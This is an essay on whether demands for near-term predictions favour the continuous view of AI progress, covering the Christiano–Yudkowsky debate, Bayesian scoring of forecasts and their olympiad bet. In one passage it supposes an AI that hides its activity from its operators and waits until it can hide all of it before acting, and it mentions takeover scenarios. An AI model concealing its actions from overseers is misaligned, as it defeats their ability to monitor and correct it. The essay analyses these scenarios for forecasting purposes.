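# Whether demands for near-term predictions favor the view that AI progress is continuous

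## The two views of AI progress and what a test can show

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe disagree about what the years before it would look like. On the continuity view, AI's capabilities and effects grow along measurable trends, so visibly weaker AI has large effects before very powerful AI arrives. On the threshold view, a small further gain in AI will at some point cause a sudden, very large change in its effects, even if the money, computing power and research behind it grow smoothly. Both sides use the word "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. Writers differ on how long a slow takeoff is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as AI Impacts summarizes him, counts decades or centuries as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes to days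 as fast.

Which view is right affects what people should do now, as the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains. In a slow takeoff, governments would see the change coming, and researchers could test their safety methods on AI somewhat below human level. In a fast takeoff, powerful AI would arrive while most people still thought it was thirty years away, and the safety methods would have to work without that testing.

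Nobody can observe the takeoff before it happens, so the argument has moved to what people can observe sooner. Each side can ask the other for near-term predictions, which are probabilities stated in advance for events whose outcomes will be known within months or a few years. The stronger testability demand is that nobody should give a theory of AI's future much credence unless it comes with predictions that people can check soon.

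### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), stated the continuity view as a prediction that could turn out wrong. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so Christiano expected several years of growth far above today's rate before output doubles in a single year.

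Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was already arguing for a very fast takeoff in 2008, does not expect that middle stage. In a transcript of his debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year and then everybody to die within seconds. On the output test, he said he would happily argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI's conversion of the solar system over a few days counts as that one-year doubling.

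Yudkowsky uses the nuclear chain reaction as one model of how AI that improves AI could behave. Each generation of neutrons in a pile of uranium sets off the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. At a factor of 0.999, a burst of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows by about as much. A plot of the factor itself would still be a smooth line, with nothing remarkable at 1.

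Christiano answers that a worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but says the gap might be only a month or an hour. He also points out that chimpanzees have, by his estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies will select for usefulness throughout development, so they will not leave an easy and enormous improvement unmade. That seems a fair reason to distrust the analogy, though it does not show that no such improvement exists. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

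The output test does separate the two men's views, but only crudely. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. If AI had no major effect on the economy until it was close to transforming it, total output would barely change and then jump. Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect a gap between ability and output. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road however well they drive, and an AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would wait to act until it could hide all of it. The test also comes too late to help people foresee a takeoff, which would be well under way by the time world output had doubled in four years.

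### The charge and the reply

The objection to the threshold view is that if its holders expect every familiar curve to continue until the day everyone dies, nothing that happens before then can count against them, even ten years of correct forecasts by their rivals. In 2021, Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost any question and pressed him to name a measure. If Yudkowsky thought revenue and benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) were the wrong measures, he could suggest another. "If you can't propose anything, I'm skeptical," Christiano wrote. On this argument, a theory that rules out nothing people could observe before the catastrophe deserves less credence than one whose holders have made predictions that could fail before then.

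Yudkowsky replies that he expects the same curves. He argued that world output tends to return to trend after a disturbance, so he too expects it to stay on trend until an AI pushes it off for good. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the two worlds "look the same until you are dead." A contest in extrapolating trends will therefore reward people who extrapolate, whether or not they know when the trends will stop mattering.

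The smooth curves often measure something other than what people care about. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The same essay imagines AIs whose perplexity falls by one point a year, and which are useless at 80 but able to take over the world at 79. A forecaster could predict the score correctly every year without knowing that 79 was special. The writer Gwern made a similar complaint about the language model GPT-3, that no one could tell beforehand from the steady fall of such scores which level would make a model useful. Christiano would not accept this as a general excuse, because he was also ready to forecast gradual change in jobs done and money paid, which are much closer to what people care about.

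### Popper and Lakatos on testing

The charge draws on the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he counted a theory as scientific only if some possible observation is incompatible with it. His model was Einstein's theory of relativity, which implied that light bends toward massive bodies. This was highly improbable under the Newtonian physics of the day, and Eddington's measurements of 1919 could have refuted the theory. Popper thought that no human behavior could contradict Freud's and Adler's psychological theories. He also insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand."

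Yudkowsky's version of the threshold view passes this test. A four-year doubling of world output, followed later by a one-year doubling, would contradict what he said. His theory is therefore falsifiable even though it has no early date attached. People who make the charge tend to confuse lacking an early date with being unfalsifiable. Popper's logic fits universal laws, which a single genuine counterexample refutes, but most forecasts about AI are probabilities, and no single outcome contradicts a forecast of 80%. So "falsifiable" here means, more loosely, that some possible observation would contradict the theory or make it much less probable.

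Popper's distinction between laws and trends also creates a problem for people who extrapolate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that a trend, unlike a law, can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. A trend therefore needs an explanation before anyone can base a prediction on it. People who hold the continuity view need to explain why capabilities and effects keep growing together, and Christiano's remark about what AI companies select for is an attempt to do so. Popper's rule about timing applies to his view as well. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff somebody could look back and find earlier systems that presaged the last one. If he is right, defenders of the continuity view could describe any history as continuous by choosing the curve afterwards.

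Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applied the question to series of theories, which he called research programs, rather than to single theories. A program has a hard core of claims that its supporters protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) called a series progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. A novel fact must be improbable, or even impossible, given earlier knowledge. Someone who sees one white swan and announces that all swans are white has made no progress in this sense, because the claim predicts only more white swans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives a contrasting example. Halley used Newton's theory to predict where and when a comet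 would return, which no rival theory could have done, and decades later it did return.

Another year of AI progress on trend does little to support the continuity view in Lakatos's terms, because its rivals and the conventional wisdom expected the same. The threshold view does contain a startling prediction, but nothing has corroborated it. Lakatos allowed for that situation. He wrote that logic can settle at once whether a theory has novel content, while confirmation "may take an indefinite time." He was harder on people who patch a theory after each surprise, such as the Marxists who explained every failed prediction after the event. A threshold theorist who explains each unexpectedly smooth year only once it is over is moving toward the same mistake.

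Lakatos also held that no experiment falsifies a theory until a better theory is available to replace it, so he saw testing as a comparison between rival theories. He gave no measure of how much a given result should change anyone's opinion. The usual tool for that is Bayes' theorem.

### Likelihood ratios

The theorem is a formula for conditional probabilities. Its central insight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, is that data confirm a hypothesis when its truth makes them probable. With two rival theories the natural quantity is the likelihood ratio: the probability that one theory gave to what happened, divided by the probability that its rival gave to it. The rule for changing one's mind is then a multiplication:

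odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* calls the same ratio the Bayes factor. If one theory makes a result three times as likely as its rival does, the factor is 3, and someone who began at even odds should move to 3 to 1. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence.

Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence* points out that a result can favor one theory over another while lowering the probability of both. In an invented example, a reader gives 50% to the continuity view, 40% to the threshold view and 10% to the idea that AI is about to stall. A leading benchmark then stays flat for three years, which had a probability of 0.10 under the continuity view, 0.05 under the threshold view and 0.90 under the stall view. The reader's probabilities should now be about 31% for the continuity view, 13% for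 the threshold view and 56% for a stall. The continuity view has gone from 1.25 to 2.5 times as probable as the threshold view, even though its own probability has fallen.

A person's prior, the odds they start from, comes from something other than the result in question. Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior reasonable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this as a standing problem for them. In the AI dispute, people's conclusions depend heavily on their priors, because those priors include whatever they have concluded from chimpanzees, chain reactions and the history of technology.

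### What "it predicts nothing" can mean

With likelihood ratios in hand, the complaint that the threshold view predicts nothing comes apart into three complaints.

A theory's failure to offer a near-term prediction may mean that it gives the same probabilities as its rival. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so no number of results can change the odds between them. Yudkowsky's position on world output before the end is close to this. It would be a mistake to lower the credence of his theory because the economy stayed on trend, since the continuity view did no better at predicting that. It is more useful to look for another observation on which the two sides differ, such as a precursor, a measurable sign that should appear before AI reaches the threshold if the threshold theory is right.

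The complaint may also mean that the theory spreads its probability widely. Suppose one forecaster puts 60% on next year's benchmark score landing in a narrow band. Her rival thinks jumps and stalls are quite possible, so he puts only 20% on that band. If the score lands in the band, the result favors her view by 3 to 1. If it lands anywhere else, the result favors his by 2 to 1, because he put 80% outside the band and she put 40%. A theory like his already loses support whenever a sharper rival is right, so marking it down again for vagueness counts the same fault twice.

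If the holder of a theory has stated no probabilities, nobody can score it, and its credence rests on its prior and on the arguments for it. Those arguments may still be good, but the holder cannot claim a later surprise as a success, because, as Popper argued, the criteria must be laid down beforehand. The arguments also have to be weighed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the case to that of a traveler who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau. The idea that a huge cliff lies just out of view needs more positive evidence than the idea that the slope continues. This is a reasonable argument about the prior, but its strength depends on how many cliffs the traveler has already met, and Yudkowsky would say there have been several.

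### Ten periods of one trend

An invented example shows how much the probabilities matter. In each future period, a measured trend either continues or breaks, where a trend break is a larger departure than the trend's past variation would suggest. Someone who holds the continuity view might give continuation a probability of 0.95 in each period, and someone who holds the threshold view might give it 0.80. Yudkowsky did not propose the 0.80 figure, which represents the view of someone who thinks sudden changes come fairly often.

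Each continuation multiplies the odds in favor of continuity by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Each break multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, which is a quarter. Over ten periods the results are these:

| Outcome of ten periods | Probability on the continuity view | Probability on the threshold view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten continuations | 0.60 | 0.11 | 5.6 to 1 for continuity |
| Nine continuations, one break | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.2 to 1 for continuity |
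| Eight continuations, two breaks | 0.07 | 0.30 | 4 to 1 for threshold |
| Ten continuations, both views at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 to 1 |

An unbroken run provides about two and a half bits of evidence for continuity. Each continuation provides a quarter of a bit, but a break provides two bits against continuity, so a single break cancels out eight continuations. How confident a reader should be after an unbroken run depends on their starting odds. A reader who started at even odds should end at 5.6 to 1 for continuity, and one who started at 4 to 1 for the threshold view should end at 1.4 to 1 for continuity.

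Counting correct predictions gives a very different result. Both forecasters think continuation is more likely than a break, so both would predict it every time, and ten continuations in a row would give each of them ten out of ten. If only the continuity forecaster had published, the tally would be ten to nothing, because only published predictions are counted. The tally would be the same even if her rival had privately also assigned 0.95 to continuation, in which case the run would not be evidence about who is right. A break also barely changes the count. With nine continuations and one break, each forecaster still gets nine out of ten, while the likelihood ratio drops from 5.6 to 1.2.

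The multiplication assumes that each period is a separate test. If ten benchmarks all rose because one company trained one larger model, they are closer to one result than to ten. Even with separate tests, the evidence builds slowly. If the 0.95 is correct, the odds shift toward continuity by about 0.14 bits per period on average, so a shift by a factor of 100 takes about 49 periods. With monthly readings, that would take about four years if each month were a separate test, which seems doubtful for most measures of AI.

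## Christiano's offer to bet Yudkowsky on anything, 2021

The dispute goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would take off. By 2021 Yudkowsky thought events had counted against Hanson's view. On 14 September that year he wrote a running commentary in a chat channel on Christiano's 2018 essay setting out the continuity view. Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued in the same channel until after midnight.

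In the bad-tempered commentary, Yudkowsky wrote that people who found Christiano's essay convincing were the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and then got "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky's remark shaped most of what followed. Christiano replied that to say such a thing Yudkowsky must have been making some kind of prediction himself. He thought Yudkowsky's view, so far as it implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right. He wanted bets about 2025 on the record so that the result would be more obvious in hindsight.

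### Looking for something to disagree about

One candidate for a bet was Codex, a programming assistant that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano guessed that its revenue would climb quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leaped ahead in two and many programmers adopted it. He might be persuaded to bet that revenue wouldn't follow Christiano's curve. Christiano turned that down because he was probably no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money. Big jumps in value surprised him, so they needed a figure that one man expected Codex to exceed and the other did not, but they never chose one.

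Christiano and Yudkowsky did differ about Codex. Christiano expected its revenue to follow a curve fairly closely, while Yudkowsky had a wide spread of outcomes in mind. If they had attached probabilities, revenue close to the curve would have favored Christiano and a leap would have favored Yudkowsky.

Christiano also suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before the catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky said this was possible under his model, but that if AI plainly caused such growth, he would agree that events were matching Christiano's view. Christiano replied that "you don't get to win until doom." Both men expected ordinary growth in most years, so an ordinary year would barely shift the odds. The only outcome that clearly favored Yudkowsky was a catastrophe without such growth beforehand, and then nobody could pay him.

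They also looked for a precursor. Yudkowsky believes humans have a "core of generality" that chimpanzees lack, some machinery of thought that lets a mind master many subjects at once. Christiano asked whether graphs of a model's errors against its size would look distinctive as AI reached that core. Yudkowsky answered that the AI might begin with no big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on tasks that were not yet popular. If so, people could not rely on existing tasks, the most obvious place to look, for a warning.

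Yudkowsky's threshold view nearly rules out one outcome that Christiano described, in which companies invest trillions of dollars in AI, and probably earn trillions from it, some time before an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model because he expected regulators and bureaucracies to keep AI from earning that much. He wanted something earlier to bet on, and the conversation moved to other topics. Still, people could check this prediction before any catastrophe, so it is too strong to say that his view rules out nothing before then.

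Christiano named outcomes that would count against his own view. He said he would be wrong if AI transformed the solar system as early as 2025, or if human gatekeepers kept AI from ever doubling the pace of AI research. He also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research reached $1 trillion in a single year after totaling only $100 billion in all previous years.

Christiano's boldest forecast was about the chip maker Nvidia. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, because it could not keep selling chips at what he took to be a tenfold markup. He admitted that he had lost the same bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. Yudkowsky had no competing forecast, but he said readers should be impressed if Christiano named the other companies in advance and then beat the market. They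 did not settle on a list of companies or a period, so even this forecast is hard to score.

### The offer

When the transcript appeared in November, Christiano posted a comment under it offering to bet "on any topic related to AI, science, or technology." Yudkowsky could choose the questions. To get things moving, Christiano listed areas where he expected to do better:

- scores on any benchmark in one, two or five years, for instance in theorem proving, language or coding
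- performance on real tasks such as translation, warehouse robots and self-driving cars
- total investment in AI research, and the market value of AI and hardware companies
- how far new papers improve on the best earlier results
- progress in technologies other than AI, such as solar power and fusion

Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break. He suggested counting breaks by taking ten quantities and seeing how many would have a year with four times as much change as any previous year. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much of AI's profit would come from businesses that were already almost as profitable in recent years.

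When he made the offer, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky gave no probability distributions, so the two had not reached the stage of finding that their distributions matched. He said he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as papers reporting surprisingly large effects or laboratories failing to invest in larger models, but that he saw more evidence against it. He wanted bets partly because he did not trust himself to judge in hindsight what Yudkowsky's view would have led someone to expect.

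Yudkowsky did not see why he had to take part. If Christiano thought the future was narrower and more predictable than other people did, he could publish his predictions for the next five years and get credit when they came true. Yudkowsky cited Dario Amodei, then the head of the AI company Anthropic, as someone who had earned credit by predicting that simply enlarging language models would lead to something like GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano answered that his own predictions felt boring to him. He said most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky were modest, roughly 5% against 20% for some surprising event, and would show up only over a batch of questions.

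The arithmetic supports Christiano on this point. If five such events all fail to happen, the result favors someone who gave each one 5% over someone who gave each one 20% by about 2.4 to 1. Christiano also asked what anyone could conclude if he published his forecasts alone and 2 events out of 20 happened. If he had given each event 5%, that result would favor him by about 1.4 to 1 over a rival who said 20%, but it would favor a rival who said 10% by about 1.5 to 1. His record therefore can't show whose forecasts were better unless the rival also gives probabilities.

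Yudkowsky's remarks about Nvidia offer a partial answer, since a forecaster can build a record against market prices or a public forecasting site without an opponent's cooperation. Such a record would show whether Christiano was a better forecaster than the public. Christiano's claim was about Yudkowsky, however, and the record would be weaker evidence of which of them was better.

Christiano softened a little as the thread went on. He said he was not sure betting was a good use of anyone's time, and that if they ended up agreeing to disagree, he had been wrong to claim the high ground. He explained that he had found Yudkowsky's commentary on his essay condescending and had wanted a way to show that Yudkowsky was more wrong than right.

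### Straight lines until the end

Yudkowsky mainly answered that he and Christiano had little to bet about. He described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply," and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until it ends the world smoothly. Since both men knew how good forecasters work, both would predict the next few years "by extrapolating straight lines while those are available."

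Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend as AI improved, until some AI could build what it wanted without asking anyone. He could make a similar claim about any measure, but he gave reasons for this one. By 2021, he said, researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the years of delay came from getting permission to sell it. An AI that cut the design time to an hour would hardly change when people got vaccinated. He thought the same held for houses, medical equipment and aircraft, where rules account for much of the cost. World output also combines many goods, each made in many stages, so speeding up one stage mostly leaves another as the bottleneck.

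Christiano thought this was too pessimistic about the rest of the economy. AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centers, and he found it unlikely that every country would refuse that help. He pointed out that this disagreement might itself lead to some earlier predictions. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated business, such as coding assistants or romantic chatbots. If AI were to transform a heavily regulated industry bit by bit over several years, that would count against his explanation for the straight line.

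Yudkowsky's second point was that people can always draw a straight line through a surprise "once they know which graph to draw." His example from outside technology was the attack of 11 September 2001. It could happen without anyone having flown a small plane into a building and killed a hundred people a year earlier. Even if someone had, the world's reactions to the two events would have been nothing like proportional.

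Christiano said that lines looked mostly straight to him with foresight as well. He argued that if some measure is always smooth but nobody can tell in advance which one, many of the measures people might reasonably have chosen must be jumping. A person who believes this should give each of them a lower chance of staying smooth than Christiano would. "So why can't I just start naming some smooth lines," he asked. His argument seems right because choosing the measures beforehand removes the benefit of hindsight and turns Yudkowsky's remark about human self-deception into a forecast about those measures.

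### AlphaGo and GPT-3

Christiano and Yudkowsky partly settled the facts in their dispute over who had been taken by surprise. They talked again later in September, joined by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, and Christiano worked out how far DeepMind's Go programs had departed from the trend.

Go programs had been improving by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. By DeepMind's figures, the best successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the old rate, but DeepMind's researchers made it in about five, which put them eleven years ahead. Some of that lead came from extra hardware, and ratings based on a program's games against itself tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Christiano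 first conceded a lead of about five years. After doing the calculation, he said his best guess was ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5."

Yudkowsky was right that playing strength had broken sharply from its trend, as Christiano's own estimate shows. Christiano thought the more famous milestone, beating the best human, was much less surprising. The first version of AlphaGo was only four or five stones stronger than the programs of four years earlier (a stone is a unit of handicap), when programs were gaining about one stone a year. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had gone looking for a unit that made the past look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. The graph did not make the victory obvious to everyone, however. In a book also published in 2014, Bostrom looked at similar rates of progress and wrote that programs might beat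 the human champion in about a decade.

Christiano attributed the break to how few people had been working on Go. Progress jumps, he said, when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and by the time AI is close to transforming the world, the field will be full of large laboratories. He admitted that he was explaining a past event and should not get much credit for it, but his explanation also implies that breaks should be common in neglected fields and become rarer as funding grows. Yudkowsky replied that rich fields contain neglected areas. Plenty of people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their airplane, and on software when a team of about fifteen built AlphaGo. The AI that ends the world, he argued, could similarly be an odd prototype outside the mainstream of a trillion-dollar industry.

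None of this shows that Yudkowsky foresaw AlphaGo. He recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good measured records, had given the program a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and he said he had not disagreed at the time. A commenter found that forecasts on two public sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, had stood at 65% and 64% on the eve of the match. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant a smaller group than all the users of those sites. On either account, he had not given AlphaGo a higher chance of winning than other people had. He also said that the years 2015 to 2020 had turned out more extreme than his view, "which sure is a case of me being wrong." The break is evidence that breaks happen, but not that he was better than Christiano at expecting them, because neither man produced a forecast from before the match.

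GPT-3 is a harder case because people disagreed about what had been surprising. In the comments, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but by his estimate ordinary progress would have reached the same score in another year or two. Gwern replied that people cared about GPT-3 because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and that nobody cared about its score. He asked Barnett to name anyone who had said in 2018 how large a model would have to be to do that. Barnett could not, but he answered that failing to forecast something discredits a view only if people who held it had tried to forecast it and got it wrong.

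Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. People want to know when humans will land on the moon, he said, and they can't work that out from a steady trend in brain size over a million years. Christiano drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought GPT-3 showed that the trends had continued when pessimists expected them to stop, which would mean that the people it surprised were those who had predicted a break.

Both readings can be correct, because they concern different quantities. Edouard Harris, another commenter, explained how a smooth process can still produce a jump. As a model grows, its skill at arithmetic may rise along a smooth S-shaped curve. But developers increase the size of their models in large steps, so one model can be at the bottom of the curve and the next halfway up. A further commenter used this idea to predict that people would find at least two cases in 2022, and at least a hundred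 by 2030, in which making a model a hundred times larger produced a disproportionate gain in ability. A runaway takeoff, if it came, would look like an unusually large case of the same thing. Anyone who holds a threshold view could make a similar forecast, which could be proved wrong within a year.

### Where the views differ and where they do not

Christiano argues that if AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised gradualists more than they surprised Yudkowsky, then the two views give different probabilities to ordinary events, and Yudkowsky should be able to name a few such events in advance. If the views agree about ordinary events, Yudkowsky cannot claim in five years that the world turned out as he had described.

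Yudkowsky avoided part of this by saying that he had not meant Christiano, whom he put in a "more clueful class" than the early readers who had agreed with Hanson. The distinction is fair, but if Christiano was not surprised, the surprises give nobody a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's.

Christiano had already told Yudkowsky in September that if their disagreement made no difference to anything they could observe, Yudkowsky should not claim that his own view had made great predictions or that the opposing view had made bad ones. Likelihood ratios support this argument, but they also limit what Christiano can claim. In the offer he posted in November, he wrote that Yudkowsky's view "makes bad predictions about lots of everyday events," but a view has not made bad predictions if its holder has given no probabilities. Christiano's explanation was that Yudkowsky could not work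 out what a sensible gradualist would forecast, and would see how good those forecasts were if the two of them went through some in advance. That may be right, but it is a guess about what would have happened if Yudkowsky had taken part.

Yudkowsky said that where Christiano expects trends to stay on course, "I shrug and say that they might stay on course or break." The two therefore disagree about ordinary events. Yudkowsky's forecasts will do slightly worse than Christiano's each time a trend holds and much better each time one breaks. These outcomes are evidence for or against his view whether or not he accepts a bet, and he can't also say that he would have drawn the same straight line as everyone else.

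### The asymmetry

In the comments, Christiano read Yudkowsky, uncharitably by his own account, as saying that Christiano might well forecast ordinary things somewhat better, but that this had nothing to do with AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). Christiano replied that his own beliefs about AGI came from models that also bear on the next few years. He said it was "an important asymmetry" if Yudkowsky's beliefs about AGI were unrelated to any near-term question on which they disagreed.

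Christiano's offer to bet Yudkowsky on anything is less important than it sounds. A result can count against either view, but only where their probabilities differ, no matter how many forecasts one side has published.

Christiano could answer that it matters where a forecast comes from. He derives both his near-term forecasts and slow takeoff from a general account of technology, in which people who spend heavily on improving something make progress in small steps. Yudkowsky takes his near-term forecasts from the trend line and his view of takeoff from somewhere else. Each correct forecast then supports Christiano's account against the idea that well-funded technologies improve in random jumps. But Yudkowsky can accept that account for nearly everything people make. He denies that it covers an AI that has taken over the work of improving AI, and forecasts about translation or chip prices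 do not test whether it does.

Some of Christiano's advantage would also have had little to do with continuity. He expected to win partly for "boring reasons," because he knew more about current AI systems. Winning for those reasons would have shown that he was the better informed of the two, which matters to a reader deciding whom to trust, but it would have been much weaker evidence about the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky made a similar point when Christiano said he would extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky replied that any superforecaster could do that, and that he could do it himself by asking one.

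Christiano's own probabilities suggest that he connected the two questions only loosely. He gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance, or odds of 7 to 3 against. In the ten-period example earlier, a single trend break counted four to one in favor of the threshold view. If Christiano had treated DeepMind's ten-year lead in Go as equally strong evidence about takeoff, his probability would have risen from 30% to about 63%. It did not, because he thought a jump in a neglected field was weak evidence about a crowded one. But if a break in Go is weak evidence about takeoff, so is an unbroken trend in some ordinary product. Trends in crowded, expensive fields close to AI research would be stronger evidence, but they made up only part of his list.

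### Ngo's request for advance predictions

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had also asked Yudkowsky for predictions that autumn, shortly before Christiano did and in the same series of conversations. They were discussing the theory of intelligence behind Yudkowsky's views. According to that theory, any mind that is good at getting what it wants will act roughly as if it multiplies each outcome's probability by its desirability and picks the action with the highest total. Ngo asked what the theory had predicted in advance, since the great theories of science usually earned their standing through such predictions.

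According to his colleague Nate Soares's summary, Yudkowsky answered that people already weigh outcomes by how likely and how attractive they are, and that this was enough evidence for him. Ngo objected that Yudkowsky was relying on the idea far more than that evidence could justify. Another colleague, Rob Bensinger, defended the answer, saying that it makes sense to ask for surprising predictions from a theory like Newton's gravity, but that nobody accepts probability theory because it predicted an eclipse.

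In an older essay, Yudkowsky called the rule about advance prediction a custom of scientists, not a theorem of probability. Mathematically, it doesn't matter whether someone writes down a theory before or after seeing the data, as long as its probabilities stay fixed. Scientists need the rule because people adjust what their theory "predicted" once they know the answer. His example of a theory that did well without it was natural selection. It offered no quantitative predictions in the nineteenth century, but people rightly accepted it because it explained so much that was already known.

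This is a good defense of expected utility as mathematics, but it does not extend to claims about takeoff. Someone could accept every theorem about rational choice and still have no idea whether AI developers will stumble on a core of generality all at once or build up to it over a decade, because that is an empirical question. And by Yudkowsky's own account, the custom of asking for advance predictions is meant for situations in which clever people explain surprises after the event, which reasonably describes the argument over AlphaGo.

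### The bets they nearly made

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement to bet on, but they came close several times. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before AI could drive freely on public roads. He worried, though, that self-driving cars might reach $10 billion in some restricted setting that had little to do with how well they drove. Neither man gave a probability, and they dropped the question.

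In the September conversation, Yudkowsky offered one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing every human at it would keep getting shorter. Christiano also expected these times to be shorter than the decades that chess and Go had taken, so they needed figures to tell their views apart. Yudkowsky foresaw that someone might collect the data and find the times shrinking, Christiano would predict that the trend would continue along the same line, and Yudkowsky would have to say that this sounded reasonable for the next five years.

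The most promising idea was a bet on many trends at once. Yudkowsky said he might buy insurance against a set of trends breaking upward, if Christiano would sell it for less than Yudkowsky thought it was worth. Cotra asked why he would not simply bet that scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, would jump faster than expected, or bet on six benchmarks if one was too noisy. Yudkowsky first wanted to know that Christiano's default forecast differed from his own. He added that he might not take such a bet even if Christiano offered it, but that other people might see the prices and be startled by how unpredictable Christiano thought the world was. If so, Yudkowsky was partly disagreeing with readers who had concluded from Christiano's essay that the future would be smoother than Christiano himself expected.

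Yudkowsky and Christiano finally gave different probabilities when theorem proving came up far down in the comments. Yudkowsky said he would not be at all surprised by a run of shocking headlines in that field within two or three years. Christiano said he would be, and they began to estimate the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

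## The bet on a mathematics olympiad gold medal, 2022 to 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which high school students write proofs for three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Graders give each proof up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky and Christiano took their test from the IMO Grand Challenge, an open challenge to build an AI that could win gold at a new olympiad under the contestants' time limits.

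Christiano, who had competed in the olympiad in 2008, at first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach. Within the same week he looked up past problems and medal cutoffs and raised his probability to 8%. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and said at least 16%. He could picture AI meeting the challenge in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether Christiano would count that as a defeat, because Christiano might say afterwards that the result was to be expected once researchers had moved from small models to large ones.

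Christiano addressed that worry in February 2022, just after OpenAI announced a theorem prover that could solve a couple of olympiad problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he published both probabilities for the bet, which was for credit as a forecaster, and said what he would conclude if he lost.

### The terms

As Christiano stated the bet, Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's olympiad could win gold. Neither man would win anything for a silver or bronze, which Christiano thought much more likely than a gold, at perhaps 20%.

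He also gave 4% to an AI solving the single hardest problem at one of those contests. He defined this as problem 6, the last on the second day, unless problem 6 was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he would use problem 3. He expected software to solve most olympiad geometry mechanically, whereas combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arranging things, often need an original idea. He felt surer about the hardest problem than about the medal, because four complete solutions are enough for gold in some years and an AI would have four chances to get an easy set of problems.

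The two men had not quite agreed on the deadline. Yudkowsky had said he would stand by his 16% for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025," so an AI finished in December might still count. Christiano had followed the Grand Challenge and required an AI built before the contest. Joseph Myers explained that rule in a chat of the Lean community (2023), which develops a language for proofs that computers can check. An AI that finishes training before anyone has seen the problems can't have learned from published solutions.

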